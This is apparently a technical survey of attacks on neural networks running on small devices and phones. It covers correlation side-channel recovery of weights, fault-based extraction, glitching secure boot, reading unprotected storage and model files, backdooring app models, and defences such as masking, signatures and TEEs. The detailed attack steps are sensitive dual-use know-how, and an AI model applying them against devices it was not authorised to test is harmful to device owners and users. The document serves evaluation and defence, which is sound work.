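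The overhead is much higher for the multiplications that take up most of an inference. One multiply-and-add instruction became ten, and the calculation needed eight registers instead of four. The researchers estimate that this would make the network about ten times slower, and that moving values in and out of memory would slow it further. In simulation, they still found eight pairs of instructions that an attacker could skip to get past the check. The arithmetic check described earlier, which compares sums over a whole layer, would add far less work, but it verifies only the multiplications and additions, not the copying or the activation function.

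A device can also make faults harder to time by waiting for a random period before a sensitive step. If a well-timed pulse succeeds 13% of the time and the device chooses among 20 equally likely delays, an attacker who always fires at the same moment would need about 154 attempts on average instead of 8. The delays slow every inference, and they don't help if the attacker recognises the sensitive step from the chip's emissions and fires in response.

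Glitch sensors monitor the supply voltage, the clock or the electromagnetic field and stop the device if they detect a disturbance. Unlike repetition, they don't slow the program, but they take up space on the chip and the manufacturer has to include them in the design. A sensor for one attack method may also miss another. For example, a voltage sensor may not respond to a laser that affects a few transistors elsewhere on the chip. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* makes the same point about hardware protections in general. *Researchers Highlight Vulnerabilities and Security Concerns in Current Approaches to TinyML* quotes researchers who found the most robust countermeasures too expensive for the smallest devices, partly because of the chip area they require.

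A company that buys a finished accelerator can't change its circuits or internal software, so it has to check the device from outside. For the Neural Compute Stick 2, Kučerák and colleagues recommend a timer that restarts the device when it stops responding, which dealt with every failure in their tests. The software provides no way to read back the loaded weights, so they suggest checking them indirectly by classifying a known image at regular intervals and reloading the model if the answer is wrong.

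The check needs more than one known image, because the damaged network that agreed with the original on 23% of images would have passed a single-image check about 23% of the time. With three images, the chance falls to about 1% if the errors are independent. Using images from different classes also guarantees that the check detects a network that always gives the same answer. The device may still misclassify inputs between the corruption and the next check.

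Testing with known images is much less likely to reveal the small changes that often occurred in VGG-11, because most of its answers stayed the same. To detect these changes, Kučerák and colleagues suggest running a second accelerator and comparing the answers, or running at least three and taking a majority vote. This multiplies the hardware cost, and an attacker who can reach all the accelerators could try to disturb more than one of them.

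## Recovering a model from physical measurements and faults

Finding damaging weight bits requires an exact copy of the network, as does crafting the strongest adversarial examples. An attacker who can read the device's storage can copy the model. If the manufacturer has locked the storage, the attacker may still recover the model from the chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, or from how its outputs change under faults.

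### What a recording of the chip reveals

A chip uses power when its transistors switch, and the amount depends on the operation and the numbers involved. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) describes two main ways to exploit this. In simple analysis, the attacker reads information directly from the shape of one or a few power recordings, called traces. In differential analysis, the attacker collects many traces and tests whether they vary as they would if a guess about the secret were correct.

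Batina, Bhasin and colleagues were the first to combine these methods against neural networks, in *CSI Neural Network* (2018), presented at USENIX Security in 2019. They recovered the number of layers and neurons, the activation functions and the weights of small networks running on microcontrollers.

Much of a network's structure is visible to the naked eye in its electromagnetic trace. *On Implementation-level Security of Edge-based Machine Learning Models*, a later survey chapter by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, shows the trace of a network with layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons. The layers appear as four distinct blocks. Within a block, each neuron appears as a run of multiplications followed by its activation function. An attacker can count the multiplications to learn how many inputs the neuron has.

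The activation function takes a characteristic time to compute. The table gives the times that the group measured, in microseconds.

| Activation function | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9.77 | 9.80 | 9.84 |
| Sigmoid | 142.9 | 163.4 | 179.2 |
| Tanh | 157.7 | 208.2 | 220.8 |

One measurement is enough to recognise ReLU. The ranges for sigmoid and tanh overlap, so the attacker has to compare several measurements.

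For this step, the attacker needs a profile, which is a set of reference times measured on a device they control. Under Méndez Real and Salvador's strict definition of full profiling, the attacker has an exact copy of the device, knows how it implements the network, and can choose its inputs. To profile the activation functions, a chip of the same model with the same software library would probably be enough.

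Larger devices can leak a network's structure in other ways. The survey chapter describes how Duddu and colleagues estimated a network's depth from its total running time, then built a substitute with accuracy within 5% of the original's. They demonstrated the attack on a server processor, and it required a copy of the same hardware. Hua and colleagues attacked an accelerator that kept its weights in external memory. Encrypting the memory did not hide the network's structure, because the pattern of memory accesses still revealed the size of each layer.

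### Recovering a weight by correlation

Weights require differential analysis. Suppose a microcontroller multiplies known inputs by a secret weight, and its power use rises with the number of 1 bits in the product. This assumption is the Hamming weight model. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on many known inputs and record the power use when the processor stores the product.
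2. For every possible weight, calculate the product with each input and count its 1 bits.
3. Compare the predicted counts with the measurements, and keep the weight whose predictions fit best.

For the inputs 3 and 7, a weight of 5 gives the products 15 (1111 in binary, with four 1 bits) and 35 (100011, with three). A weight of 6 gives 18 (10010, with two) and 42 (101010, with three). If the device uses more power for products with more 1 bits, a higher power reading for the input 3 than for the input 7 fits a weight of 5 but not a weight of 6.

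Real traces contain noise, so the attacker uses many inputs and measures the fit with the correlation coefficient. For predictions p and measurements t with averages p̄ and t̄, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_n (p_n-\bar p)(t_n-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (p_n-\bar p)^2\,\sum_n (t_n-\bar t)^2}}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect fit. Constant offsets and units don't affect the coefficient, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power a single bit uses. The next table adds two inputs and compares four guesses with invented measurements of 4.2, 2.9, 4.8 and 2.1.

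| Guessed weight | Input 3 | Input 7 | Input 11 | Input 13 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −0.97 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.99 |

An attacker cannot distinguish a weight of 5 from a weight of 10 using the products alone, because doubling a binary number shifts its bits to the left without changing how many of them are 1. The running sum, to which the processor adds each product, can help. Suppose the neuron's second weight and second input are both 1 in both runs. If the first weight is 5, first inputs of 3 and 7 give sums of 16 and 36, which have one and two 1 bits. If the first weight is 10, the sums are 31 and 71, which have five and four 1 bits.

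But the attacker doesn't know the second weight either, so has to test both together. The weights 10 and 2 give the sums 32 and 72, which again have one and two 1 bits. Doubling all of a neuron's weights always produces this tie if the sums are positive. A negative sum breaks it, because doubling a negative number in the usual binary format removes a 1 bit. For example, −5 is 11111011 and −10 is 11110110. Quantization can also break the tie, because it normally stores the largest weight in a layer as 127 or −127, and twice that doesn't fit into 8 bits. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker who knows how the developer quantized the network knows this before measuring anything.

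On many chips, power use depends more on how many bits of a register change when a new value overwrites the old one than on how many bits are 1. For these chips, the attacker uses the Hamming distance model, which means predicting the number of changed bits. The rest of the attack is the same.

CSI NN attacked 32-bit floating-point weights one byte at a time. This requires 1,024 guesses per weight, 256 for each of the four bytes, compared with about 4.3 billion for guessing the whole weight at once. The attack proceeded from the first layer to the last, using each recovered layer to calculate the inputs of the next. The effort grew only linearly with network size because one set of traces was used for many weights.

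A correlation attack needs no profile, but the attacker must know the network's structure and inputs. A device's owner can usually choose the inputs and collect as many traces as they like. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues point out in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) that cryptographic devices often change their keys, which limits the number of useful traces, but neural networks have no such mechanism.

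### Attacks on commercial accelerators

Accelerators are harder targets than microcontrollers because they perform many calculations at once, and each adds noise to the measurement of the others. The structure of the model may still leak. TPUXtract (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) is a framework for extracting hyperparameters, design choices such as the number of neurons in a layer. An attacker needs these before using correlation analysis to recover the weights. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which cites TPUXtract, is about adding side-channel protection to Edge TPUs, Google's accelerators for small devices.

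The most detailed recent results on recovering weights come from attacks on edge GPUs, which are graphics processors built for devices such as robots and cameras. In 2025, the BarraCUDA attack recovered weights from an edge GPU through its electromagnetic emissions, but needed millions of traces. In March 2026, Horvath and colleagues attacked a newer device, NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, while it was using its Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply whole matrices. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network with 8-bit weights.

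They improved on the earlier attack by modelling what the GPU does in parallel. A GPU runs its program in groups of 32 threads, called warps, and in this network each warp multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. BarraCUDA predicted the power use of a single thread and treated the rest as noise. Horvath and colleagues added up the predicted bit changes for all 16 results:

$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{16}\text{HD}\big(s_i^{\text{old}},\,s_i^{\text{new}}\big)$$

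In this formula, s is the content of a register before and after the calculation, and HD is the number of bits that differ between the two. The paper gives two averages for the number of traces needed to recover the weights, 100,000 and 300,000. The same weight appears at several moments in each trace because a convolutional filter slides across the image. When the researchers combined three such moments for one weight, the correct value ranked first after just over 10,000 traces.

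At ten inferences a second, an attacker could collect 100,000 traces in less than three hours. But the demonstration depended on choosing the inputs. Each instruction combined four weights from a filter, so the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero to test one weight at a time. This reduced the number of guesses from 4.3 billion for all four weights together to 256 for each weight. An attacker can do this in the first layer, but the inputs to deeper layers are the outputs of earlier ones.

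They also had to find where the chip leaked, so they located the GPU with infrared images and then compared emissions for fixed and random weights at different probe positions. An attacker would need a practice device running their own network to make this comparison, even though the correlation step uses no stored profile.

Horvath and colleagues also recorded a desktop graphics card running a language model, with an antenna 100 cm away behind glass. Assuming they already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation, they used 2 million traces to rank 5,106 candidates for the eighth. In tests on three weight matrices, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They don't consider this attack practical yet.

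### Why copying a whole network is harder

Recovering one layer is much easier than recovering a complete trained network. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) examined the difference in simulation. The attacker knew the exact number of changed bits, without noise, and errors in one weight could affect the recovery of later ones. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to make a copy as accurate as the original on CIFAR-10, with the AES cipher included for comparison.

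| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher, exact key | 1 | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small convolutional network | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

A network's depth affects recovery more than its number of weights. Correlation works only if the inputs to a weight vary. In deep layers, many inputs are always zero or take only a few values, because a classifier gradually discards detail that is irrelevant to the class. Qaiss and colleagues got better results from natural photographs than from random images, which produced less variety in deep layers. They also used the position in the image where each weight's inputs varied most. For VGG-11, the attack produced a working copy only when they did this.

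Rounding is another obstacle. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16. If the running sum is 10 and the input is 1, the weights 0.5 and 0.5005 both give a new sum of 10.5, so no measurement of that sum can tell them apart. These collisions become more common as the sum grows. Even with 150,000 perfect traces, the attack did not recover every weight of the small network exactly.

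An attacker rarely needs exact weights, and rounding also hides the small errors in the copy. Larger errors may be easy to fix. In the small network's last layer, the attack sometimes reversed the sign of all the weights for one class, so the copy consistently got that class wrong. An attacker could notice this with a few labelled images and reverse the signs again.

Adding a little noise raised the number of traces needed for the small network from 5,000 to 200,000, and doubling the noise raised it to 400,000. To find a realistic noise level, the researchers increased the noise until their simulated attack matched BarraCUDA's success rate. They then attacked a trained image classifier with 12.24 million traces and recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.7% in the second. BarraCUDA had done much better, but its network had random weights, and its evaluation used the true earlier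 weights at each step, so errors could not build up.

These results may underestimate the risk to microcontrollers. A typical 8-bit weight has only 255 possible values, and adding integers involves no rounding. Qaiss and colleagues leave integer networks to future work, but Batina and colleagues say in their survey chapter that fixed-point numbers make the attack easier. Small networks also have fewer layers in which the variety of inputs can fall. The failure on ResNet-18 is therefore not evidence that a ten-layer quantized network is safe.

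Attackers can also combine measurements with mathematics. A ReLU neuron switches on where its weighted sum passes zero, so at that point its inputs x, weights w and bias b satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i x_i+b=0$$

Enough such points determine the weights and bias up to a common factor. Finding these points from the network's outputs alone has worked mainly for small, high-precision networks. Qaiss and colleagues describe a 2026 attack by Coqueret and colleagues that uses electromagnetic emissions to detect whether individual neurons are on or off. The attack extends the mathematical approach to networks that aren't fully connected, without having to infer the weights from power use.

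### Recovering a user's inputs

The attacker's target may be the data that the device processes, not the model. Encryption protects a medical image on its way to the device, for example, but the device has to decrypt the image before the network can use it.

An attacker who knows the weights can also use correlation analysis to recover the inputs, by guessing input values instead of weights. In a fully connected first layer with 50 neurons, the processor multiplies each input by 50 different weights, so one inference provides 50 measurements of each input. This is why Batina and colleagues could recover inputs from a single trace once they knew the network. Recovery from one trace matters because a user's photograph or fingerprint may pass through the device only once, whereas an attack on weights can use thousands of runs with known inputs.

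An attacker could combine the two attacks by buying a device, extracting its model at leisure, and then using the model to recover inputs from someone else's device of the same type. They would still have to get a probe close to that device while the owner was using it. The survey chapter lists input recovery attacks on microcontrollers and on an FPGA accelerator, and notes that most such attacks target the first layer, where the network handles the raw data.

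Some private information can be read directly from a trace. In the traces that Horvath and colleagues recorded from the desktop card, each token (a word or part of a word) that the language model generated appeared as a separate block, so anyone with such a trace can see how long the reply was.

### Reading weights through faults

Faults can reveal weights too, because the change in the network's output depends on the number that the fault altered. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to use this to extract a model. It considers a common way of building products, in which a developer takes a public image classifier, replaces its last layer and trains only the new one. The attacker then knows every layer except the last, and also knows the inputs x that reach the last layer.

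The attack reverses the sign of one product of an input and a weight. Write w_ij for the weight from input i to class j, and p for the probabilities that softmax reports. Softmax has the property that ln(p_j/p_k) equals the difference between the scores of classes j and k. Reversing the sign of x_i w_ij lowers the score of class j by 2x_i w_ij and leaves the other scores unchanged. If p′ are the probabilities after the fault, it follows that

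$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{2x_i}\left[\ln\frac{p_j}{p_k}-\ln\frac{p'_j}{p'_k}\right]$$

Suppose there are two classes, the input is 3, and the fault lowers the probability of the first class from 59.9% to 45.0%. The log-odds of that class fall from 0.40 to −0.20, so the weight is 0.60/(2 × 3) = 0.10. The same method recovers a bias, without dividing by the input.

In software simulations with 64-bit numbers, the error in the recovered parameters was below 10⁻¹³. A real attack would need one successful fault for each parameter, each aimed at a different moment. A last layer with 512 inputs and 10 classes would require 5,130 faults. The attacker also needs the probabilities, so a device that reports only the winning class would block this calculation. Rounding the probabilities would make it less precise.

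SNIFF relies on the separate sign bit of floating-point numbers. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the top bit always changes the weight by 128, so an attacker learns nothing about the other bits from the size of the change. The attacker can instead recover an integer one bit at a time with a safe-error attack, which uses only whether a fault had any effect.

An attacker can use the laser described earlier, which can only set bits to 1, to find bits of a weight that are 0. For example, the weight 5 is stored as 00000101. Aiming at the bit worth 4 changes nothing because that bit is already 1. Aiming at the bit worth 2 makes the processor read 7, which may change the output. A changed output proves that the bit was 0, but an unchanged output is ambiguous, since the bit may have been 1 or the error may have been too small to affect the output. The attacker therefore needs inputs for which a small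 error visibly changes the output.

In 2023, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues published a safe-error attack for extracting embedded networks. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* classifies it as a precise laser attack that can target any layer of a network on a Cortex-M3 microcontroller. The attack exploits the same type of fault that Dumont and colleagues used to lower accuracy, so evaluators who find this fault should treat it as a threat to the model's secrecy as well as its accuracy.

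Extraction may not require such precise faults. In 2026, Mun, Huh and Han used electromagnetic pulses to disrupt the softmax step on an 8-bit microcontroller and extract the output layer's weights and biases. They assume random bit flips, so an attacker doesn't have to hit a chosen bit. But the output layer is often a small part of the network.

### What a stolen model does to a robustness test

Once an attacker has read out the model, a black-box robustness score no longer applies to them or to anyone they share the copy with. If every unit of a product carries the same weights, reading them out of one dismantled device exposes every unit. A white-box score remains valid because it is measured against an attacker who already knows the weights.

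Qaiss and colleagues tested how good a copy has to be to help an attacker. They used copies to make adversarial examples that changed each colour value by at most 5/255, then tried these on the original network. For the small network without measurement noise, a copy recovered from 5,000 traces was as useful for this as the original. It was more effective than a substitute they trained on CIFAR-10 to represent the usual black-box attacker. Many of the copy's weights were still slightly wrong, so a defence that only prevents exact recovery isn't enough.

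Even an incomplete copy helps an attacker. The researchers kept the layers they had recovered and trained the rest from scratch. With more recovered layers, they needed fewer labelled images to match the original model's accuracy, and their adversarial examples fooled the original more often. With realistic noise, even the first layer was hard to recover, so it isn't clear how much an attacker would gain on real hardware.

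An attacker with a stolen copy of a model can also avoid defences that a cloud service applies to queries, such as limiting their number or adding noise to the answers. The attacker can prepare adversarial examples offline and show the device only the finished ones. They can also compute gradients and search for the most damaging weight bits, which makes the white-box assumption behind most bit-flip attacks realistic.

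An evaluator who wants to rely on a black-box score therefore has to show that the device resists extraction. Without such evidence, it is safer to report the white-box score.

### Masking and shuffling

Masking splits each secret into random parts, called shares. To mask the weight 5 (0101 in binary), a device could draw the random number 9 (1001) and combine the two with "exclusive or", which gives 12 (1100). It then processes 9 and 12 separately instead of working with 5. Because it draws a new random number each time, the power used for either share alone is unrelated to the weight. The attacker has to combine measurements of both shares in a second-order attack, which usually takes many more traces.

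Addition is hard to mask efficiently because each carry depends on both shares of each number, and the circuit has to compute it without ever bringing the shares together. Dubey and colleagues built a masked FPGA design for a binary network that recognised handwritten digits. The product of its circuit area and running time was 5.4 times that of the unprotected design. A faster adder cut this to 4.7 times.

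The masked design had higher overhead but showed no first-order leakage in tests with millions of traces. The survey chapter reports that an unprotected binary network on an FPGA leaked its weights after only 200 traces. A different masked adder halved the overhead again, but its leakage became statistically significant after 270,000 traces. An attack would probably need more traces than that, because recovering a weight is harder than detecting leakage.

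Shuffling randomises the order of the calculations, so the attacker doesn't know which neuron a given part of the trace belongs to. Dubey and colleagues start each layer at a random neuron and continue in order from there. They calculate that this multiplies the traces needed for a second-order attack by the square of the number of neurons in a layer, or about a million for their layers of 1,010 neurons. They tested up to 3 million traces without finding second-order leakage. But there are only 1,010 possible orders, so an attacker who could recognise one neuron in the trace would know the position of all the others.

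The design protects weights and biases but does not cover the network's structure, the user's inputs, or fault attacks. Its overhead may also be a poor estimate for other networks, because weights of −1 and 1 reduce multiplication to a choice of sign, whereas an 8-bit network would have to mask actual multiplications.

A device that uses random numbers to detect faults may still expose its weights. In the protected multiply-and-add calculation described earlier, the processor removes the effect of the random number before comparing the two results. The true running sum therefore appears in a register, where correlation analysis could target it.

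Metal shielding can stop an antenna across the room from picking up the signal, according to Horvath and colleagues, but it is much less effective against an attacker who has the device and can remove the shield.

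## Firmware, storage and the software around the model

An attacker who can read a device's storage can copy the model directly, whereas recovering its weights from the chip's emissions can take hundreds of thousands of measurements. An attacker who can write to the storage can replace the model. The model starts as a file on the manufacturer's server, reaches the device at the factory or in an update, and stays in storage until the device needs it. A runtime library then interprets it and may pass it to an accelerator. Attackers can interfere at every step, often with ordinary software tools.

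In *SoK*, a survey of AI models on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks on the model file are often more practical than attacks through the input. A phone's user normally controls what the camera sees, while anyone can install an app and examine its model. This argument is weaker for a camera facing a street, where any passer-by can control part of the input.

### Updates

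Many small devices have no full operating system, so an update usually replaces the whole firmware, including the model. Huckelberry and colleagues describe Minerva, an update system for such devices that checks incoming files only with a checksum, a short number calculated from the file by a public rule. A checksum catches transmission errors, but an attacker who alters the file can calculate a new one that matches. Anyone who knew the update format could send the device a different model, or firmware that forwards its sensor data to them. The updates are also unencrypted, so an eavesdropper could copy the model in transit.

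A digital signature prevents an attacker from substituting an altered file. The manufacturer calculates the signature from the original file with a private key, and the device checks it with the matching public key. Without the private key, the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the altered file. SUIT, an internet standard for updating small devices, includes signatures by default and encryption as an option.

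Lack of storage rarely justifies leaving out signatures. In RIOT-ML, an operating system for machine learning on microcontrollers, SUIT and the networking and cryptographic software together take up about 55 kilobytes. Huckelberry and colleagues cite a speech-command model that leaves about 312 kilobytes free on a chip with 1 megabyte of flash.

A valid signature proves where a file came from, but not that its contents are safe. If someone plants a backdoor before the manufacturer signs the model, the signature is still valid. Old firmware with a known weakness also keeps its valid signature, so the device has to refuse versions older than the one installed. Checking the signature also doesn't guarantee that the weights stay intact while the network runs, because Rowhammer or a laser can change them after the check.

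### Storage and debug ports

Huckelberry and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers used debug ports or read the storage chip directly to extract the memory of three Amazon products and several devices from Google, LG, Samsung and Asus. Removing the debug connector from the circuit board gives little protection, because an attacker can put it back.

Many microcontrollers have a read-out lock that blocks the debug port's access to memory but still allows updates. What the lock protects varies even within one manufacturer's range. On some of the smallest STM32 chips, it covers flash but not working memory, so an attacker may be able to read a user's data there. These chips also have a separate setting that prevents changes to flash, but it covers at most 4 kilobytes. One of the smallest networks in the bit-flip experiments, a speech-command recogniser with 22,600 parameters, would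 need more than five times that much.

A lock inside the processor doesn't protect a separate memory chip, which an attacker can read directly. If the weights are stored on such a chip, the manufacturer has to encrypt them to keep them secret.

Huckelberry and colleagues scored attacks on a ten-point severity scale. Overwriting a device's memory scored 6.1, fault injection 5.7, reading the memory 4.6 and adversarial examples 4.2. They rated both memory attacks as low in complexity and the other two as high.

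### Secure boot

Secure boot prevents a device from starting with firmware that the manufacturer hasn't approved. *ARMORY* (2021), a paper on fault simulation, describes a small program in the chip that nobody can change after production. When the device starts, this program fetches the firmware and checks its signature. It runs the firmware if the signature is valid and otherwise shuts the device down.

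Secure boot protects the model only if the signature covers it. If the weights are in a separate file that secure boot doesn't check, an attacker can replace them and the device will start normally. If the device checks the firmware on an external chip and then copies it to working memory, an attacker who controls that chip could supply the genuine firmware for the check and altered firmware for the copy. Copying the firmware first and checking the copy prevents this. Secure boot also doesn't hide the firmware from anyone who can read the storage.

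A single branch instruction may determine whether the device runs or rejects the firmware, which makes it a natural target for fault injection. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used voltage faults to defeat the entire boot security of the Nvidia Tegra X2, a chip found in Tesla and Mercedes-Benz cars. They ran their own code with the highest privileges and extracted decryption keys for later stages of the boot process. If a manufacturer encrypts the model with such keys, this kind of attack exposes the model too.

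A fault injection attack can be practical even if it rarely succeeds, because someone who has the device can restart it as often as they like. *Physical and Software Based Fault Injection Attacks Against TEEs in Mobile Devices* (2024), a survey, describes an attack that bypassed Android's secure boot in 83 of 15,000 attempts (0.55%), or about once every 15 minutes. The researchers used the chip's own emissions to time the faults, so they didn't need the added timing signal that made many of the attacks on running networks easier.

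Altered firmware fails the check again at the next start, so an attacker who wants lasting control has to repeat the fault. Bittner and colleagues suggest that a small hardware implant could repeat it. An attacker who wants to steal a key or model has to succeed only once, because what was stolen remains useful after the restart.

A fault can also defeat the protection against old firmware. *Combining static analysis and dynamic symbolic execution in a toolchain* (2023) describes an attack in which one fault made WooKey, a secure USB storage device, start an outdated version. WooKey stores two versions so that it can keep working during an update, and the code that chose between them had no protection against faults. An evaluator therefore has to test the code that chooses the version as well as the signature check.

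### How many shipped models are unprotected

For many phone apps, none of this effort is necessary. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) analysed 46,753 Android apps and found that 41% of those with on-device models didn't protect them. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, later collected about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models, of which 48.8% were unprotected. Many of the models were duplicates, and 33.8% of the roughly 3,000 distinct models were unprotected. The problem had not improved over the period.

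These figures imply that each unprotected model appeared in about eight packages on average and each protected one in about four. Unprotected models may be more popular with developers. The survey may also have counted some protected models several times, because encrypting the same model with different keys produces different files.

Large companies leave models unprotected too. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), who all work for the company Skyld AI, found that a Google service that detects nudity in images stored its model unencrypted on the phone. They used a copy of the model to evade the detection.

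These figures are all for Android apps, which anyone can download and unpack. They don't show how many microcontrollers have readable models, since an attacker first has to intercept the firmware or read it from a device.

Attacks through the input are much more effective when the attacker has a copy of the model. Phone models usually come in a format that doesn't support computing gradients, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool, REOM, that converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps into one that does. White-box attacks on the converted models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for black-box attacks. This gap is far larger than the one Mądry and colleagues measured for their hardened network.

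Attackers can also change a model after its release. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which researchers added a backdoor to the models of 54 out of 116 Android apps without the training data. In a 2023 study, researchers changed the code that prepares images for the models, without changing the models themselves, and the attack worked in 81.6% of 320 apps. These results overstate the danger to other users, because an attacker still has to persuade a victim to install the altered app or get it onto the victim's device in some other way.

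### Encrypted models

Most devices have enough computing power and memory for encryption. On a Pixel 6 phone, Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1-megabyte model in 0.02 seconds. Huckelberry and colleagues report that a compact implementation of the AES cipher takes up less than a kilobyte on a microcontroller.

An encrypted model is hard to protect because the device needs the key to use it. Some developers have shipped the key in the same package as the encrypted file. Even if the key is well hidden, the device usually decrypts the weights into ordinary memory before running the network, and an attacker with full control of their own phone can copy them from there. *NeuroDeX* (2025) reports that 66% of the protected models in the 2020 survey could still be extracted.

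Later attempts were less successful. Nayan and colleagues tried to extract ten encrypted models from memory and recovered none in complete, usable form. *THEMIS* (2025) reports that an existing extraction method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models in a small trial. But some of the obstacles Nayan and colleagues met were unrelated to encryption, such as apps that wouldn't run the model without a local bank account or a phone number from a certain country. Someone who wants one particular model could get around these requirements, so encryption is better at preventing mass copying than at stopping a person determined to steal that model.

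Encryption alone doesn't prevent changes to the model. In counter mode, a common way to use AES, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted model. An attacker who knows the file's layout could therefore flip high-order bits in the biases without the key. The CoarseHammer attack showed that such flips can disable a network even if the attacker doesn't know its weights.

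The device needs a separate integrity check to detect this. Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, which links an Android app to its model and verifies a hash of the model when the app starts. It worked automatically for 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the start-up time. But the check runs inside the app, so an attacker who can modify the app may be able to remove it.

Some developers disguise the model instead. The DynaMO tool mixes up a network's operations and weights so that they give correct results only when run together. With DynaMO, an attacker could extract 52.5% of the weights, down from 98.8%, but working memory use rose by 28%. Other developers compile the network into machine code, which leaves no model file to copy. But Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a 2024 tool that reconstructed 18 common networks from such code with 99% accuracy.

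### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose memory other software, including the operating system, can't read. If the device decrypts and runs the model there, an attacker who has taken over the operating system still can't copy the weights.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) mainly restricts software access. Arm's TrustZone, a common TEE on phones, doesn't encrypt its memory, so Huckelberry and colleagues warn that an attacker could read the weights by tapping the connection to a memory chip. Isolation also doesn't stop a chip from leaking information through its power use or a fault from corrupting its calculations. TrustZone isn't available on the smallest Arm microcontrollers, the Cortex-M0 and M0+.

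Running a whole model in a TEE can be slow because the TEE's protected memory is small and it often cannot use the accelerator. Newer designs reduce this slowdown. Huang and colleagues describe TZ-LLM, which gives the TEE access to a phone's AI accelerator. The first word of a language model's reply took 5% to 28% longer to appear than without protection, and the rest of the reply was 1% to 5% slower.

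Another approach is to protect only the most important parts of the model. NNSplitter keeps 0.002% of the weights in the TEE, which would be about 220 weights in a network with 11 million. Without them, accuracy falls to 10%, though a thief may be able to repair the network with further training.

Some designs keep the weights secret by disguising them before sending them to an unprotected accelerator. The ArrowMatch attack broke several of these schemes for language models. Developers often start from a public model and adjust it, so the private weights remain similar to the public ones. If a disguise only multiplies a group of weights by a secret number, it does not change the group's direction. For example, (1, 2) multiplied by 3 becomes (3, 6), which has the same direction. An attacker can match that direction to the public model and work out the original weights. ArrowCloak, a defence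 by the same researchers, randomises the directions too, but takes about 46% longer than sending the weights undisguised.

Few developers use systems like ShadowNet, which splits a network between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and a graphics processor. Nayan and colleagues reproduced ShadowNet's published results but couldn't test it on the models they had collected from real apps. They also had to choose how to disguise the weights, split the network by hand and write two programs for each model. A chip may have a TEE that the model doesn't use, so an evaluator has to check which parts of the model, if any, run in it.

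### Bugs in the code that loads the model

An attacker can also use a model file to attack the device that opens it. The file specifies the number and size of the network's layers, and the runtime library uses these values to reserve memory. If the library does not check them, a malicious file can make it write outside the reserved area and possibly run the attacker's code.

Suppose a file declares a table with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. The table has 2³² entries, one more than the largest value a 32-bit counter can hold, so the counter returns to 0. The library then reserves no memory for the table, and any entries it writes overwrite other data.

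In August 2025, several bugs of this general kind became public in ExecuTorch, Meta's library for running models on phones and other edge devices. Averlon's *CVE-2025-54952* describes an integer overflow that makes the library reserve too little memory. *CVE-2025-54949* (2025), in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a memory overflow during loading, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54951* (2025) covers a group of related overflows. According to all three entries, the bugs could let an attacker run code and have a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Another database's entry for *CVE-2025-54949* lists version 0.7.0 as the fix and reports no known exploitation as of 12 August 2025.

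A score of 9.8 is based on the assumption that an attacker can reach the software over a network without a password or any action by the user. That assumption fits an app that downloads models from strangers better than a device that loads only models signed by the manufacturer. But the library has to verify the signature before it interprets the file, because interpreting a malicious file is what causes the damage.

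A bug in the library may do more harm on a microcontroller, because often no operating system isolates the library from the rest of the firmware. However, many microcontrollers load only a model that the developer compiled into the firmware, and an attacker who can replace that model can usually replace the rest of the firmware too, without exploiting a bug. On larger devices, the driver that passes work to the accelerator deserves particular attention because drivers often have more privileges than apps, so a bug there could give an attacker control of the whole device.

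### Which attack to test first

An attacker will usually choose the easiest method that works, and each protection changes which method is easiest. The table shows which attacks are likely to remain as a manufacturer adds protections, assuming each protection works as intended.

| Protection | Likely way to copy the model | Likely way to change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unpack the app, intercept an update or read the storage | Send a false update or overwrite the storage |
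| Signed updates and secure boot | Same as above | Exploit a software bug or cause a fault during start-up |
| Also encryption and locked debug ports | Copy the decrypted weights from memory, or obtain the key through a fault during start-up | Same as above |
| Also a TEE for the whole model | Tap an external memory chip, measure emissions or attack the start-up | Disturb the memory or processor during inference |

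Adversarial examples remain possible in every row, since none of these protections changes how the network responds to its input.

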